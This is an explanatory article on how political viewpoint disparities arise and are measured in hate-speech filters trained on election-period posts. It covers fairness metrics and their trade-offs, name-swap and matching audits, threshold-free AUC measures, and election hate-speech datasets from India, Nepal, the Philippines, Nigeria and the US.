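# Political bias in hate-speech filters trained on election-period text

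## What hate-speech filters do, and why election text raises a fairness question

A hate-speech filter, or classifier, is a program that scores text for hatefulness and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Social media companies use these filters because their users write more than staff could read. In July 2026 the US digital-rights group EFF wrote that automated moderation, which many platforms had expanded hurriedly during the 2020 pandemic, had become "the new norm". Most filters learn from posts that people have already judged to be hateful or not. Researchers collected many of those posts during election campaigns, when insults, party slogans and candidates' names often appear together. A filter that learns from such text may treat one side's ordinary speech as hateful, or overlook that side's abuse. A viewpoint disparity is any difference in how a filter treats posts from different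 political sides or attacks on them. Whether a given disparity is unfair is a separate and harder question.

### From post to decision

In a campaign between two made-up parties, Harbour and Meadow, a Harbour supporter writes: "Meadow voters are idiots, and the migrants they let in are rats." The platform's filter gives the text a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score has no effect on the post until another system acts on it. According to Meta (2022), Facebook and Instagram use one model to predict whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system may then delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers.

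If the platform deletes everything that scores above 0.95 and sends everything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer, the Harbour post waits for a person to read it. At 0.97, it would have been deleted unread. According to Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, hate-speech filters on large platforms have worked roughly this way, removing posts automatically only at very high confidence. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, explained that the company set a high threshold because a lower one would remove more posts that look like hate speech but aren't, including posts by people who describe or condemn the abuse they have met. Posts below the threshold may stay up with reduced reach, and a count of deletions won't include them.

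A company can change a filter's threshold without retraining the model. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that its filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. Such a change spares some harmless posts but leaves some hateful ones up. Reviewers also affect scores. Meta and YouTube train their models on reviewers' decisions, so a decision on the Harbour post today helps set the score of a similar post next month. Large language models now do much of that reviewing at Meta, as heise online reported in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

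### Learning from labels and reading a policy

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built a simple filter in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms that internet users had identified as hate speech and drew about 25,000 of the matching tweets at random. At least three paid workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and the majority's choice became its final label. The researchers then represented each tweet as a set of features, mostly its words and short word sequences, and fitted a logistic regression to them. This formula gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

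The weights in such a formula record which features went with which label, and none of them represents what hate speech is. The finished filter caught 61% of the tweets that the workers had labelled as hate speech, and only 44% of the tweets it classified as hate speech had that label. It did best on tweets full of racist and homophobic slurs, but it missed a tweet declaring that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to live in the United States, which contained no slur against a particular group. It also misjudged a gay man's praise for an openly queer actor, apparently because of the words "gay" and "queer". A shortcut is a word or topic that a filter treats as a sign of hate only because the two occurred together in its training data. A candidate's name or a campaign hashtag can become a shortcut as easily as "gay" did.

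Newer classifiers replace the simple formula with a neural network, but they still learn from labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rule from the examples. The model OpenAI was releasing is instead a large language model that takes a written policy and the text to judge, then returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a moderator can change the rule by editing the policy.

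The older method still has advantages over the newer one. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can judge more accurately than a model that reasons through a policy, and that such reasoning takes too much time and computing power to apply to every post on a platform. In some domains, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the posts they flag to the larger model, so any post they miss gets no second check. The newer method also still depends on human judgement, because OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts.

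### Hate speech, offensive speech and the voter

The United Nations definition of hate speech, which *Down the Rabbit Hole* (2023) quotes, covers communication that attacks a person or group "on the basis of who they are", and lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender. Lawyers and platforms call such traits protected characteristics. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, the current rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", based on ten protected characteristics: race, caste, ethnicity, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion, disability and serious illness. Offensive speech is a broader category that includes swearing, mockery and personal insults, whoever the target is.

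Meta's list of protected characteristics does not include party allegiance. Neither does the list in YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, though it does include age and veteran status. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a filter that other companies can build into their products, and classes hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an industry test for chatbots, explicitly excludes political affiliation from its hate category and gives Republicans and trade unionists as examples.

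Meta's rules therefore treat the two halves of the Harbour post differently. "Meadow voters are idiots" insults people for how they vote, so it is offensive but not hate speech. Calling migrants rats is a dehumanising comparison, which Meta forbids in its most severe tier. That tier covers migrants even though immigration status is not one of the ten characteristics. The rule would not have applied if the author had instead called Meadow's border policy a disgrace.

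Some researchers and lawmakers count political belief as a protected characteristic. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) includes political belief and association among the protected grounds it collects from law. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) has a label for hate against people over their political affiliation or ideology, and cites human rights treaties that forbid discrimination over political opinion. The case for protection is that people are persecuted for their opinions, and the case against it is that a campaign consists largely of attacks on what other people support.

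*Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) tested how existing filters handle attacks on voters. The team replaced the usual targets in a set of template test sentences with "Trump voters", which produced 354 attacks and 106 harmless sentences. Judging by the published scores, the identity-attack category of Google's Perspective API, a scoring service that closes on December 31, 2026, caught about 16 of the 354 attacks. The hate category of LlamaGuard, an openly available safety model, caught about 42. OpenAI's hate category caught roughly 287, although OpenAI's definition of hate doesn't cover voters. Evidently, a classifier trained on examples responds to the form of a hateful sentence and only partly to its target. With its other categories also switched on, including harassment, the OpenAI filter caught all or nearly all of the attacks.

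Willats and colleagues work for Contextual AI, which makes a rival system built on a language model and a written policy, so their comparison is not neutral. When the policy listed Trump voters as a protected group, the company's system flagged 333 of the 354 attacks on them. When the team took Trump voters off the list, without retraining the system, it let through 447 of the full set of 460 sentences. The list gave imperfect control, though, since removing homeless people while keeping Trump voters reduced the number of attacks on Trump voters that the system caught from 333 to 301.

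Training data often fails to separate hateful text from offensive text. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets using a list of supposed hate terms, and the workers who labeled them judged 5% to be hate speech and 76% to be merely offensive. A dataset with a single yes-or-no label has to place the merely offensive tweets in one of its two classes. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in this field and found 34 with a plain binary label, which might stand for hateful, aggressive, toxic or abusive. For 23 of the datasets, the creators had reported no definition. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), an evaluation of moderation models, used one general definition in its early experiments, then gave the models a separate definition for each dataset. One of these definitions excludes abuse that does not target a protected group. A filter trained on a dataset with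 a looser definition would flag "Meadow voters are idiots", which would be an error under the stricter one.

### What a campaign adds

Harmful content makes up no more than 3% of tweets, according to an estimate cited in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022). A researcher who sampled at random would pay people to read thousands of harmless tweets, so collectors search instead for hateful words, or for social and political topics known to attract abuse. Election posts contain both. They also contain harmless slogans, hashtags and names that appear alongside the abuse, and a filter can learn to treat these as signs of hate. Garg and colleagues noted that researchers had so far given little attention to bias by political affiliation, compared with race and gender.

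Parties also fight elections over migration, the place of religion in public life and transgender rights, and voters can hardly argue about these without mentioning the protected groups concerned. Platforms have written exceptions to allow such argument. Meta allows criticism of immigration policy. It also allows people to call others mentally ill on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, on the ground that political and religious debate contains such claims. YouTube may exempt campaign speeches in the public interest. A filter that scores each sentence in isolation has little information for applying these exceptions.

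The date of a post can also matter. Meta ordinarily permits attacks on ideas and beliefs, but it may remove one that is likely to contribute to imminent harm to the people who hold them, and one of the signs it looks for is "a period of heightened tension such as an election". It could therefore remove a post in the week of the vote that it would have allowed months earlier. Mistakes also do more harm near an election. If a platform wrongly deletes a post three days before polling and restores it on appeal a week later, the post returns too late for readers to act on it before the vote. Leaving abuse up also does harm, because people who expect a stream of it may stay out of the debate.

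### Speaker, target and labeller

Calling a filter "biased against Harbour" is ambiguous because several people's politics are involved in each post. The author of the invented post supports Harbour (the speaker's side), and the post attacks Meadow voters and migrants (the target's side). The filter also learns from people who decided whether posts like this one were hateful, and they have political views of their own.

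Each of these needs its own test. To find out whether the filter protects one party's voters better than the other's, a researcher can replace "Meadow voters" with "Harbour voters", change nothing else and compare the scores. The speaker's side is harder to isolate because most filters receive only the text. It can still affect the scores indirectly, since supporters of different parties use different words and write about different subjects. A fair test would compare how many harmless posts by each party's supporters the filter wrongly flags. To test the labeller's side, the researcher would ask Harbour and Meadow voters to label the same posts and see where they disagree.

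A filter can disadvantage one camp as targets and the other as speakers. For example, it could be lenient towards insults against Meadow voters and still flag Harbour supporters more often, because they post more about migrants. The speaker and target can also belong to the same camp, as when a Harbour supporter calls a moderate Harbour candidate a traitor.

### The competing worries

Many conservatives believe that filters and the rules behind them silence their side. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded part of the complaint in January 2025. He promised to drop restrictions on immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse", and cited "recent elections" as a catalyst (Fortune, 2025). He also said that the old restrictions had ended up shutting down opinions, and that Meta would move its US content reviewers from California to Texas to try to reduce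 political bias (Truth on the Market, 2025). This is his view of his company's rules and staff, not a measurement of what the filters did. However, even accurate enforcement will remove more of one party's posts if that party campaigns on immigration and gender and the rules are strictest on those subjects.

Advocates for minorities and dissidents fear that platforms will wrongly remove legitimate posts and leave harmful ones up. Platforms have often cited an error rate of 10 to 20% for their automated tools, and Kayyali thinks it highly unlikely that the errors fall evenly on all users. EFF cites internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from Meta, which showed that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure presumably means 77% of deletions, and because it concerns terrorism filters,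 it applies to hate speech only by analogy. The same documents showed that Meta's systems missed a good deal of hate speech that its rules prohibited. When Meta loosened those rules in 2025, advocates for vulnerable groups warned that the change could lead to harm offline.

Others reply that unequal flagging may follow from unequal conduct. Suppose Harbour and Meadow supporters write 1,000 posts each, and 40 of the Harbour posts and 20 of the Meadow posts attack people for a protected characteristic. A filter that made no mistakes would flag 4% of the Harbour posts and 2% of the Meadow posts, so equal totals would indicate errors. But the counts of 40 and 20 depend on a definition of hate speech and a labeller's judgement. If many Meadow posts abuse Harbour voters, for example, adding voters to the list of protected groups could reverse the totals even though the posts stayed the same.

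## How a gap between political sides is measured

One political side may write more hate speech than the other, so an auditor needs labels showing which posts are hateful as well as a count of flagged posts. The labels divide each side's posts into four groups: hateful posts that the filter flagged (true positives, TP), hateful posts it missed (false negatives, FN), harmless posts it flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless posts it did not flag (true negatives, TN). The usual fairness measures are ratios of these counts, and they often give conflicting results for the same filter. Some of that conflict follows from arithmetic when the two sides have different base rates (the hateful share of each side's posts). In that case, even a filter that made no mistakes would flag the two sides at different rates.

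### Four gaps

For each side, the auditor calculates:

- flag rate = (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- false positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

A gap is one side's figure minus the other's. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of one party's harmless posts and 2% of the other's, the false positive gap is 3 percentage points. That gap matters most to people who never write anything hateful. People attacked by one side depend on the filter's recall on that side's posts, and reviewers deciding how far to trust a flag need to know the filter's precision.

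Suppose sides A and B each write 10,000 posts, and 200 of A's and 600 of B's are hateful. The filter has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate on both sides.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 200 | 600 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 160 | 480 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 196 | 188 |
| All posts flagged | 356 | 668 |
| Flag rate | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
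| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 45% | 72% |

B's supporters can accurately complain that the filter flags their posts almost twice as often as A's, and A's supporters that most flags on their posts are mistakes, while most flags on B's are correct. Yet the filter misses the same share of hateful posts from each side and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is about 58% for A and 76% for B, so a researcher who compared only F1 scores would conclude that the filter works worse on A's posts, even though its error rates are identical for both sides.

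### Why the gaps cannot all close

Let p stand for a side's base rate and N for its number of posts. The side has p × N hateful posts and (1 − p) × N harmless ones. The filter therefore makes recall × p × N correct flags and FPR × (1 − p) × N wrong ones, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the correct share of all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must equal (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Putting these together and rearranging gives:

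FPR = recall × p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision

The false positive rate is 0.80 × 0.0204 × 1.225 for side A and 0.80 × 0.0638 × 0.392 for side B. Both come to 0.02. The factor p/(1 − p) is about three times as large for B as for A. If recall and the false positive rate are equal, the last factor must be about a third as large for B, so B's flags are more precise. If precision is equal instead, recall or the false positive rate must differ. The exceptions are trivial, such as a filter that never flags a harmless post.

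*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for either group. The two findings were compatible. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

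An engineer can still choose which gap to accept. Suppose a platform wanted flags on both sides of the example to be correct 45% of the time. If it kept recall at 80%, the filter would have to flag 588 of B's harmless posts instead of 188, a false positive rate of 6.3%. If it kept that rate at 2%, recall on B's posts would have to fall to about 26%, and the filter would miss roughly 450 of B's 600 hateful posts. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it is better to accept unequal precision and keep both error rates equal, as the filter in the example does.

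A related theorem covers the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Calibration within groups requires scores to match the actual share of hateful posts on each side, so 80% of each side's posts that score 0.8 should be hateful. Balance for the positive class requires hateful posts from both sides to have the same average score, and balance for the negative class requires the same of harmless posts. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or both sides have the same base rate of hateful posts. Even satisfying them approximately requires approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges, so a platform could not avoid it by replacing its filter with reviewers.

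Neither result concerns the flag-rate gap, which a platform can always close, though doing so creates new errors. In the example, it would have to add 312 flags to A's posts or remove 312 from B's. Only 40 of A's unflagged posts are hateful, so at least 272 of the new flags would be wrong. Only 188 of B's flagged posts are harmless, so removing 312 flags would release at least 124 hateful posts. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, call equal flag rates "independence" and argue that it may be undesirable where one side's posts are more toxic. They prefer "separation", which allows flag rates to differ as far as legitimate reasons, such as hate speech, explain the difference. One advantage of the flag-rate gap over the other measures is that an auditor can calculate it without deciding what counts as hateful.

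### How the labels change the answer

Now suppose a second team of labellers reviews B's 600 hateful posts and decides that 200 of them, perhaps harsh posts about immigration, are legitimate opinion. The filter had flagged 160 of those 200. The unchanged filter still flags 668 of B's posts, but B now has 9,600 harmless posts, of which 348 were wrongly flagged (the earlier 188 plus 160). B's false positive rate rises from 2% to about 3.6%, while its recall stays at 80%, because the filter caught 320 of the 400 posts still labelled hateful. Precision on B's posts falls from 72% to 48%, close to A's 45%. The relabelling would therefore change an auditor's findings from equal error rates and a large precision gap to a higher false positive rate for B and similar precision.

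This kind of relabelling is realistic because people disagree about what counts as abuse. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) notes that content some people consider abusive may look to others like partisan disagreement, and that labellers' own politics can affect where they draw the line. Chouldechova raises a similar problem with reoffending. Courts observe only the offences that police solve, so an audit of a risk score may mislead if police catch one group more often.

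Some of a filter's measured errors can also be disagreements about what counts as hate speech. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four language models on HateCheck, a published suite of 3,728 short test cases. All four models got the same 26 cases wrong, when fewer than three would be expected if their mistakes were independent. In 24 of the 26, the text abused an individual (for example, "You are human garbage") or attacked something other than a protected group. HateCheck labels these cases non-hateful, and the models called them hateful. Insults to a party's voters are disputed in the same way, so under a narrow definition the side that writes more of them will appear to have more false positives.

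### Comparing error rates by speaker

The most direct audit compares the filter's errors on posts by each side's supporters. The auditor first collects posts from authors whose politics are known, then asks people to label the posts without seeing the authors' politics or the filter's scores. The auditor then runs the filter, calculates the four measures for each side, and checks whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce.

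Recall is the hardest of the four to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 posts from side A would contain only about 20 hateful ones, and a recall figure based on 20 posts is uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The auditor could instead sample more of the posts that the filter scored highly, and correct for this when calculating the rates. But the hateful posts that the filter misses have low scores, so the audit must include enough low-scoring posts too.

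Many researchers avoid the shortage by using test sets with far more hate than a real feed contains. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) balanced an existing hate-speech dataset so that each of ten targeted groups had equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful examples. This makes error rates easier to compare, but it also sets every base rate to 50%. On such a set, the filter in the worked example would have a precision of about 98% for both sides, which would hide the gap between 45% and 72% that reviewers would see in practice. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better to a real platform, provided that the test posts resemble the real ones.

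### Swapping names in identical sentences

Error rates for each side's speakers reflect both the filter's behaviour and differences in what the two sides write. A swap test removes those differences by changing only the name of the target, and the auditor doesn't need to know who wrote the text.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tested how a toxicity model's scores changed when only the name in a sentence changed. They drew 1,000 comments containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she" from each of four sources: comments on politicians' Facebook posts, comments on other public figures' Facebook posts, Reddit and a fitness forum. They replaced the pronoun with each name from a list of controversial people and scored every version. Starting from pronouns meant that the sentences were not already typical of one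 person. On average, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names in the same sentence differed by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some names raised the average score by over 0.03, and politicians' and actors' names were more strongly associated with toxicity than musicians' and athletes' names.

Small shifts in score matter only if they move a post across the threshold. To see how often this happens, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared which sentences the model labelled toxic when they contained the pronoun and when a name replaced it. Roughly 10 to 40% of the toxic labels could flip, depending on the threshold. High thresholds did not prevent this, so a platform that acts only on very high scores may still treat otherwise identical attacks differently.

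Raw false positive rates can mislead even on a carefully built test suite, as one comparison by Wang and Song shows. Their method uses the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for seven protected groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 non-hateful. For each template, they record an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, then calculate:

excess error of a group = average, over all templates, of (error on that group − mean error on the other six)

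The gap between two political parties would be the difference between a filter's error rates on the same sentences about each party. The model GLM-5.3-Flash had a raw false positive rate of 10.4% on statements about Black people and at most 3.6% on those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess was only 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people came from test cases in which speakers reclaim a slur, and HateCheck includes such cases for only some groups. An election dataset could produce a similarly misleading gap if it contained more quoted abuse or sarcasm about one party than about the other.

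Other gaps remained after the control. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases) above 95%, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Another gap is more relevant to election arguments. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often, and described one, "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country", as legitimate commentary on immigration policy. When Wang and Song gave it HateCheck's written definition, which doesn't mention immigration status, the gap rose to 6.7 points.

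Researchers have applied the same design to political names. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and asked seven language models, in six languages, how positive each sentence was towards the person named. The models tended to rate sentences more positively when they named left-wing politicians and more negatively when they named far-right ones. A model could misjudge sentiment but not hatefulness, or the reverse. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) found that OpenAI's filter flagged negative comments about some demographic groups but allowed the same comments about others. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, Rozado also found that the filter flagged negative comments about Democrats far more often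 than those about Republicans.

Some filters give high scores to everything, which complicates comparisons between them. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 125 groups, 17 of them ideological, with a fixed stock of hateful phrases to make 958,500 sentences, and ran these and some harmless ones through seven systems. For sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 on Mistral's. But Mistral's service also averaged 0.943 across all groups, so its score for "woke people" reflects general strictness. GPT-4o gave the same sentences an average of 0.464, below its overall average of 0.569. An auditor looking for a viewpoint disparity therefore has to compare each system's scores for different groups before comparing systems.

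All swap tests assume that the two versions of a sentence deserve the same score. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since comparing a man to Hitler is not like comparing him to Gandhi. It can also fail for parties, when an accusation fairly describes one party's record but smears the other. A varied set of sentences reduces the problem, because a few bad pairs then have little effect on the average. Sentences whose meaning depends on party history are better left out, although they are common in real campaigns.

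### Matching comparable posts

A third design keeps real posts and tries to compare similar ones. Jiang and colleagues applied it to YouTube, using 84,068 comments on 258 political videos. They counted a comment as moderated if it appeared in a snapshot from January 2018 but not in one from June. They assigned each video a political side using a published ideology score for its publisher.

For each comment, the researchers also recorded possible legitimate reasons for removal, including whether it contained swear words, the video's views, likes and dislikes, whether the publisher was politically extreme, and whether fact-checkers had found misinformation in the video. Exact matches are hard to find with dozens of combinations of features, so the team summarised each comment's features in a propensity score, the estimated probability that a comment with those features appears under a video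 of a given political leaning. They matched comments with the closest scores, then compared how often comments on each side had disappeared. Before matching, comments under right-leaning videos were significantly more likely to disappear, but the difference was no longer significant after matching.

How convincing this is depends on which reasons for removing comments count as legitimate. Besides swearing, Jiang and colleagues controlled for several other types of word, including "lie" and the names of countries such as Mexico. Suppose a filter had learned "Mexico" as a shortcut for hate, and commenters under right-leaning videos used the word more often. Matching on country words would then compare comments containing the shortcut only with each other, so the measured gap would not include the unfairness. Controlling for dislikes can hide bias in a similar way, because a platform that responds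 to complaints may remove more comments where political opponents gather to complain. With too few controls, however, real differences in conduct look like bias. The study also used a word list instead of human judgements of hatefulness, so it could not calculate false positive rates or recall.

Another weakness of matching is that the auditor may not know who removed a post. Commenters presumably deleted some of the missing comments themselves. The team simulated such deletions, along with biased fact-checkers and different cut-offs for a video's political leaning, and reported that the result held under moderate versions of these scenarios. Extreme versions sometimes produced a gap, but in both political directions.

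### Scores that do not depend on a threshold

A gap measured at one threshold may shrink or reverse at another. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that use the whole range of scores. Three of them build on the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates hateful from harmless posts perfectly, and random scoring would give 0.5.

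Subgroup AUC for side B compares B's hateful posts with B's harmless ones. A low value means that the filter separates them poorly. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares B's harmless posts with everyone else's hateful posts. For example, suppose three hateful posts from side A score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and two harmless posts from side B score 0.10 and 0.65. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the value is 0.83. The exception is the pair in which B's harmless post scores 0.65 and A's hateful post scores 0.60, so any threshold low enough to catch all of A's hateful posts would also catch that harmless one. BNSP AUC compares B's hateful posts with everyone else's harmless ones, and a low value suggests that the filter will miss hateful posts from B.

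These measures were tested on two versions of the toxicity model behind Google's Perspective API. On artificial test sentences, the older version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for the word "homosexual", meaning that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so checking only sentences that contain the word would have revealed almost no problem. Retraining with extra harmless examples raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91. Values were lower and more variable on real comments, which suggests that swap tests with simple templates understate the problem.

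An AUC can miss a disparity if the filter raises one side's scores but still ranks hateful posts above harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap. For hateful posts, it equals one half minus the probability that a random hateful post from the rest of the data outscores one from side B. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. A second version compares harmless posts in the same way. In one simulated case where all of a group's scores had shifted slightly upwards, the AUCs were 0.99 or 1.0 but the average equality gap was 0.42. None of their measures detected a group whose scores were spread more widely around the same average, even though that group would have more posts near the extremes.

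These AUCs also work when base rates differ between groups. The same team reported in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that its earlier measure, Pinned AUC, fails when groups have different shares of hateful posts. Such differences are normal. In the team's human-labelled data, 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Threshold-free measures still rely on trustworthy labels, and they do not directly measure the gap in a particular platform's decisions. If a company deletes only posts that score above 0.95, its users experience the gap at 0.95, which an average over all thresholds can hide.

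### Working out an author's politics

To measure a gap between speakers, researchers need to know which side each speaker supports, and few datasets record this. They can ask speakers directly or infer their politics from the accounts they follow, the links they share, their profiles or their posts. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes detecting ideology as the first step in dealing with political bias, and notes that politicians reveal their ideology through the slogans they choose. Slogans are convenient evidence, but they are also part of the text that a hate-speech filter classifies.

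Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* that if an auditor groups authors by their words, any difference in how a filter treats the groups may come from those same words. They therefore inferred race, gender, age and country from profile photos and stated locations, not from the tweets. This affected the findings, as certain slurs and vulgar words in their English data were more typical of white authors, whereas an earlier study that inferred race from text had associated them with Black authors.

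A made-up example shows how much assigning posts to the wrong side can distort the measured gap. Two sides each write 10,000 harmless posts, and 1,000 on each side contain the word "border". The filter wrongly flags 10% of posts with that word and 1% of the rest, so both sides have a false positive rate of 1.9%. An auditor's method assigns every "border" post to side B and assigns the rest correctly. The auditor then finds a false positive rate of 1% for A and about 2.6% for B, although the filter treats the two sides identically.

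Random mistakes have the opposite effect and shrink a real gap. If a is the share of the supposed A group who really belong to B, and b is the share of the supposed B group who really belong to A, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Placing authors on the wrong political side shrinks the measured gap, as long as the misplaced authors are typical of their true side. When Huang and colleagues asked crowd workers to check a sample of profiles, the inferred age group was right about 83% of the time, race 88% and gender 94%. If an auditor inferred politics as accurately as age, about 17% of each group would be on the wrong side, and a true gap of 4 percentage points would appear as about 2.6. Politics may well be harder to infer, since a face doesn't show how someone votes. An audit that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment unless it also reports how accurately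 it sorted the authors.

Some audits use a proxy for the author's politics. The YouTube study used the leaning of the video, so it counted a left-wing commenter arguing under a right-wing video as right-wing. Its result applies to commenters' own politics only to the extent that people comment on videos they agree with. Authors whose politics are easy to infer are also probably the ones who post about politics most, and a gap among committed partisans may not hold for ordinary voters.

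### How often researchers test for fairness

Most published studies of hate-speech filters do not fully report an analysis of fairness or bias. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy assessed 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 against ten quality criteria. According to the summary of their review in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026), only 20 of the 56 studies (35.7%) fully reported such an analysis, while 44.6% gave information about computing costs. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to fully report on fairness. The share that compared political sides is presumably smaller than 35.7%, given how little attention political bias has received.

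## What election-period datasets contain

The makers of election datasets seldom record the politics of the people who wrote the posts, but they usually report how they collected them, which affects what a filter can learn. Of the 135 hate-speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 73 used keyword or hashtag searches, 26 used posts sent to chosen pages or accounts, and 25 used posts by chosen users. Many combined these methods. Any of them can collect more abuse, or more harmless speech, from one political side than from the other.

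### Hashtags, party names and candidates' accounts

*Uncovering Political Hate Speech During Indian Election Campaign* (Jafri, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) introduced IEHate, a set of 11,457 Hindi tweets about India's state elections, posted from November 1, 2021 to March 9, 2022, the day before the results. *CHUNAV*, a later paper by most of the same team (Jafri, Rauniyar and colleagues), describes in more detail what appears to be the same collection, since the count and dates match. The team searched for neutral hashtags such as #UPelections and #PunjabElections, and labelled 970 tweets (8.5%) as hateful. Their definition covers hostility towards people for their political beliefs or party, so it would include "Meadow voters are idiots", which Meta's rule leaves out. The labels record whether a hateful tweet attacks an individual, an organisation or a community, but not which party the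 target or the author belongs to.

To collect tweets about Nepal's local elections of May 13, 2022, Thapa, Rauniyar and colleagues, in *NEHATE*, searched for the names of the three largest parties and words such as "voters" and "resignation". They labelled 14% of their 13,505 tweets as hateful. Their examples of hateful hostility include a tweet that likens voting for the ruling parties' alliance to causing the country an accident, a comparison that would be considered ordinary criticism in many campaigns.

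The Philippine dataset is less well documented publicly. Its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, is titled *hate speech filipino* and lists 10,000 training tweets from the 2016 presidential election, plus 4,232 each for validation and testing. The fields for the labelling process, the annotators and known biases are blank. Researchers have nonetheless treated the dataset as a general test of Filipino. *Improving Large-scale Language Models and Resources for Filipino* (2021) used it as one of three benchmarks for new language models, alongside a set of texts on dengue fever and one made from news articles.

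*EkoHate* (Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,398 tweets from the accounts of three candidates in the 2023 election for governor of Lagos, Nigeria, and from the replies to them. The tweets are in English, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and mixtures of these. They are labelled "normal", "abusive", "hateful" or "contempt", the last being for hostile remarks in a neutral tone, such as "You will still be voted out of office sir." By the published counts, about 18% of the tweets are labelled "contempt". EkoHate records which candidate's account each tweet came from, but this doesn't always identify the target's side, since a hateful reply may come from an opponent attacking the candidate or from a supporter attacking someone else.

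Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, came closest to recording which side each speaker supported. They collected 382,210 tweets from six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election to one week after it, and labelled 3,000 of them for hatefulness and for stance towards each candidate. Stance doesn't always show allegiance, because a person who attacks Biden may not support Trump. Their hateful category, 11.7% of the labelled tweets, also includes offensive name-calling such as "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon".

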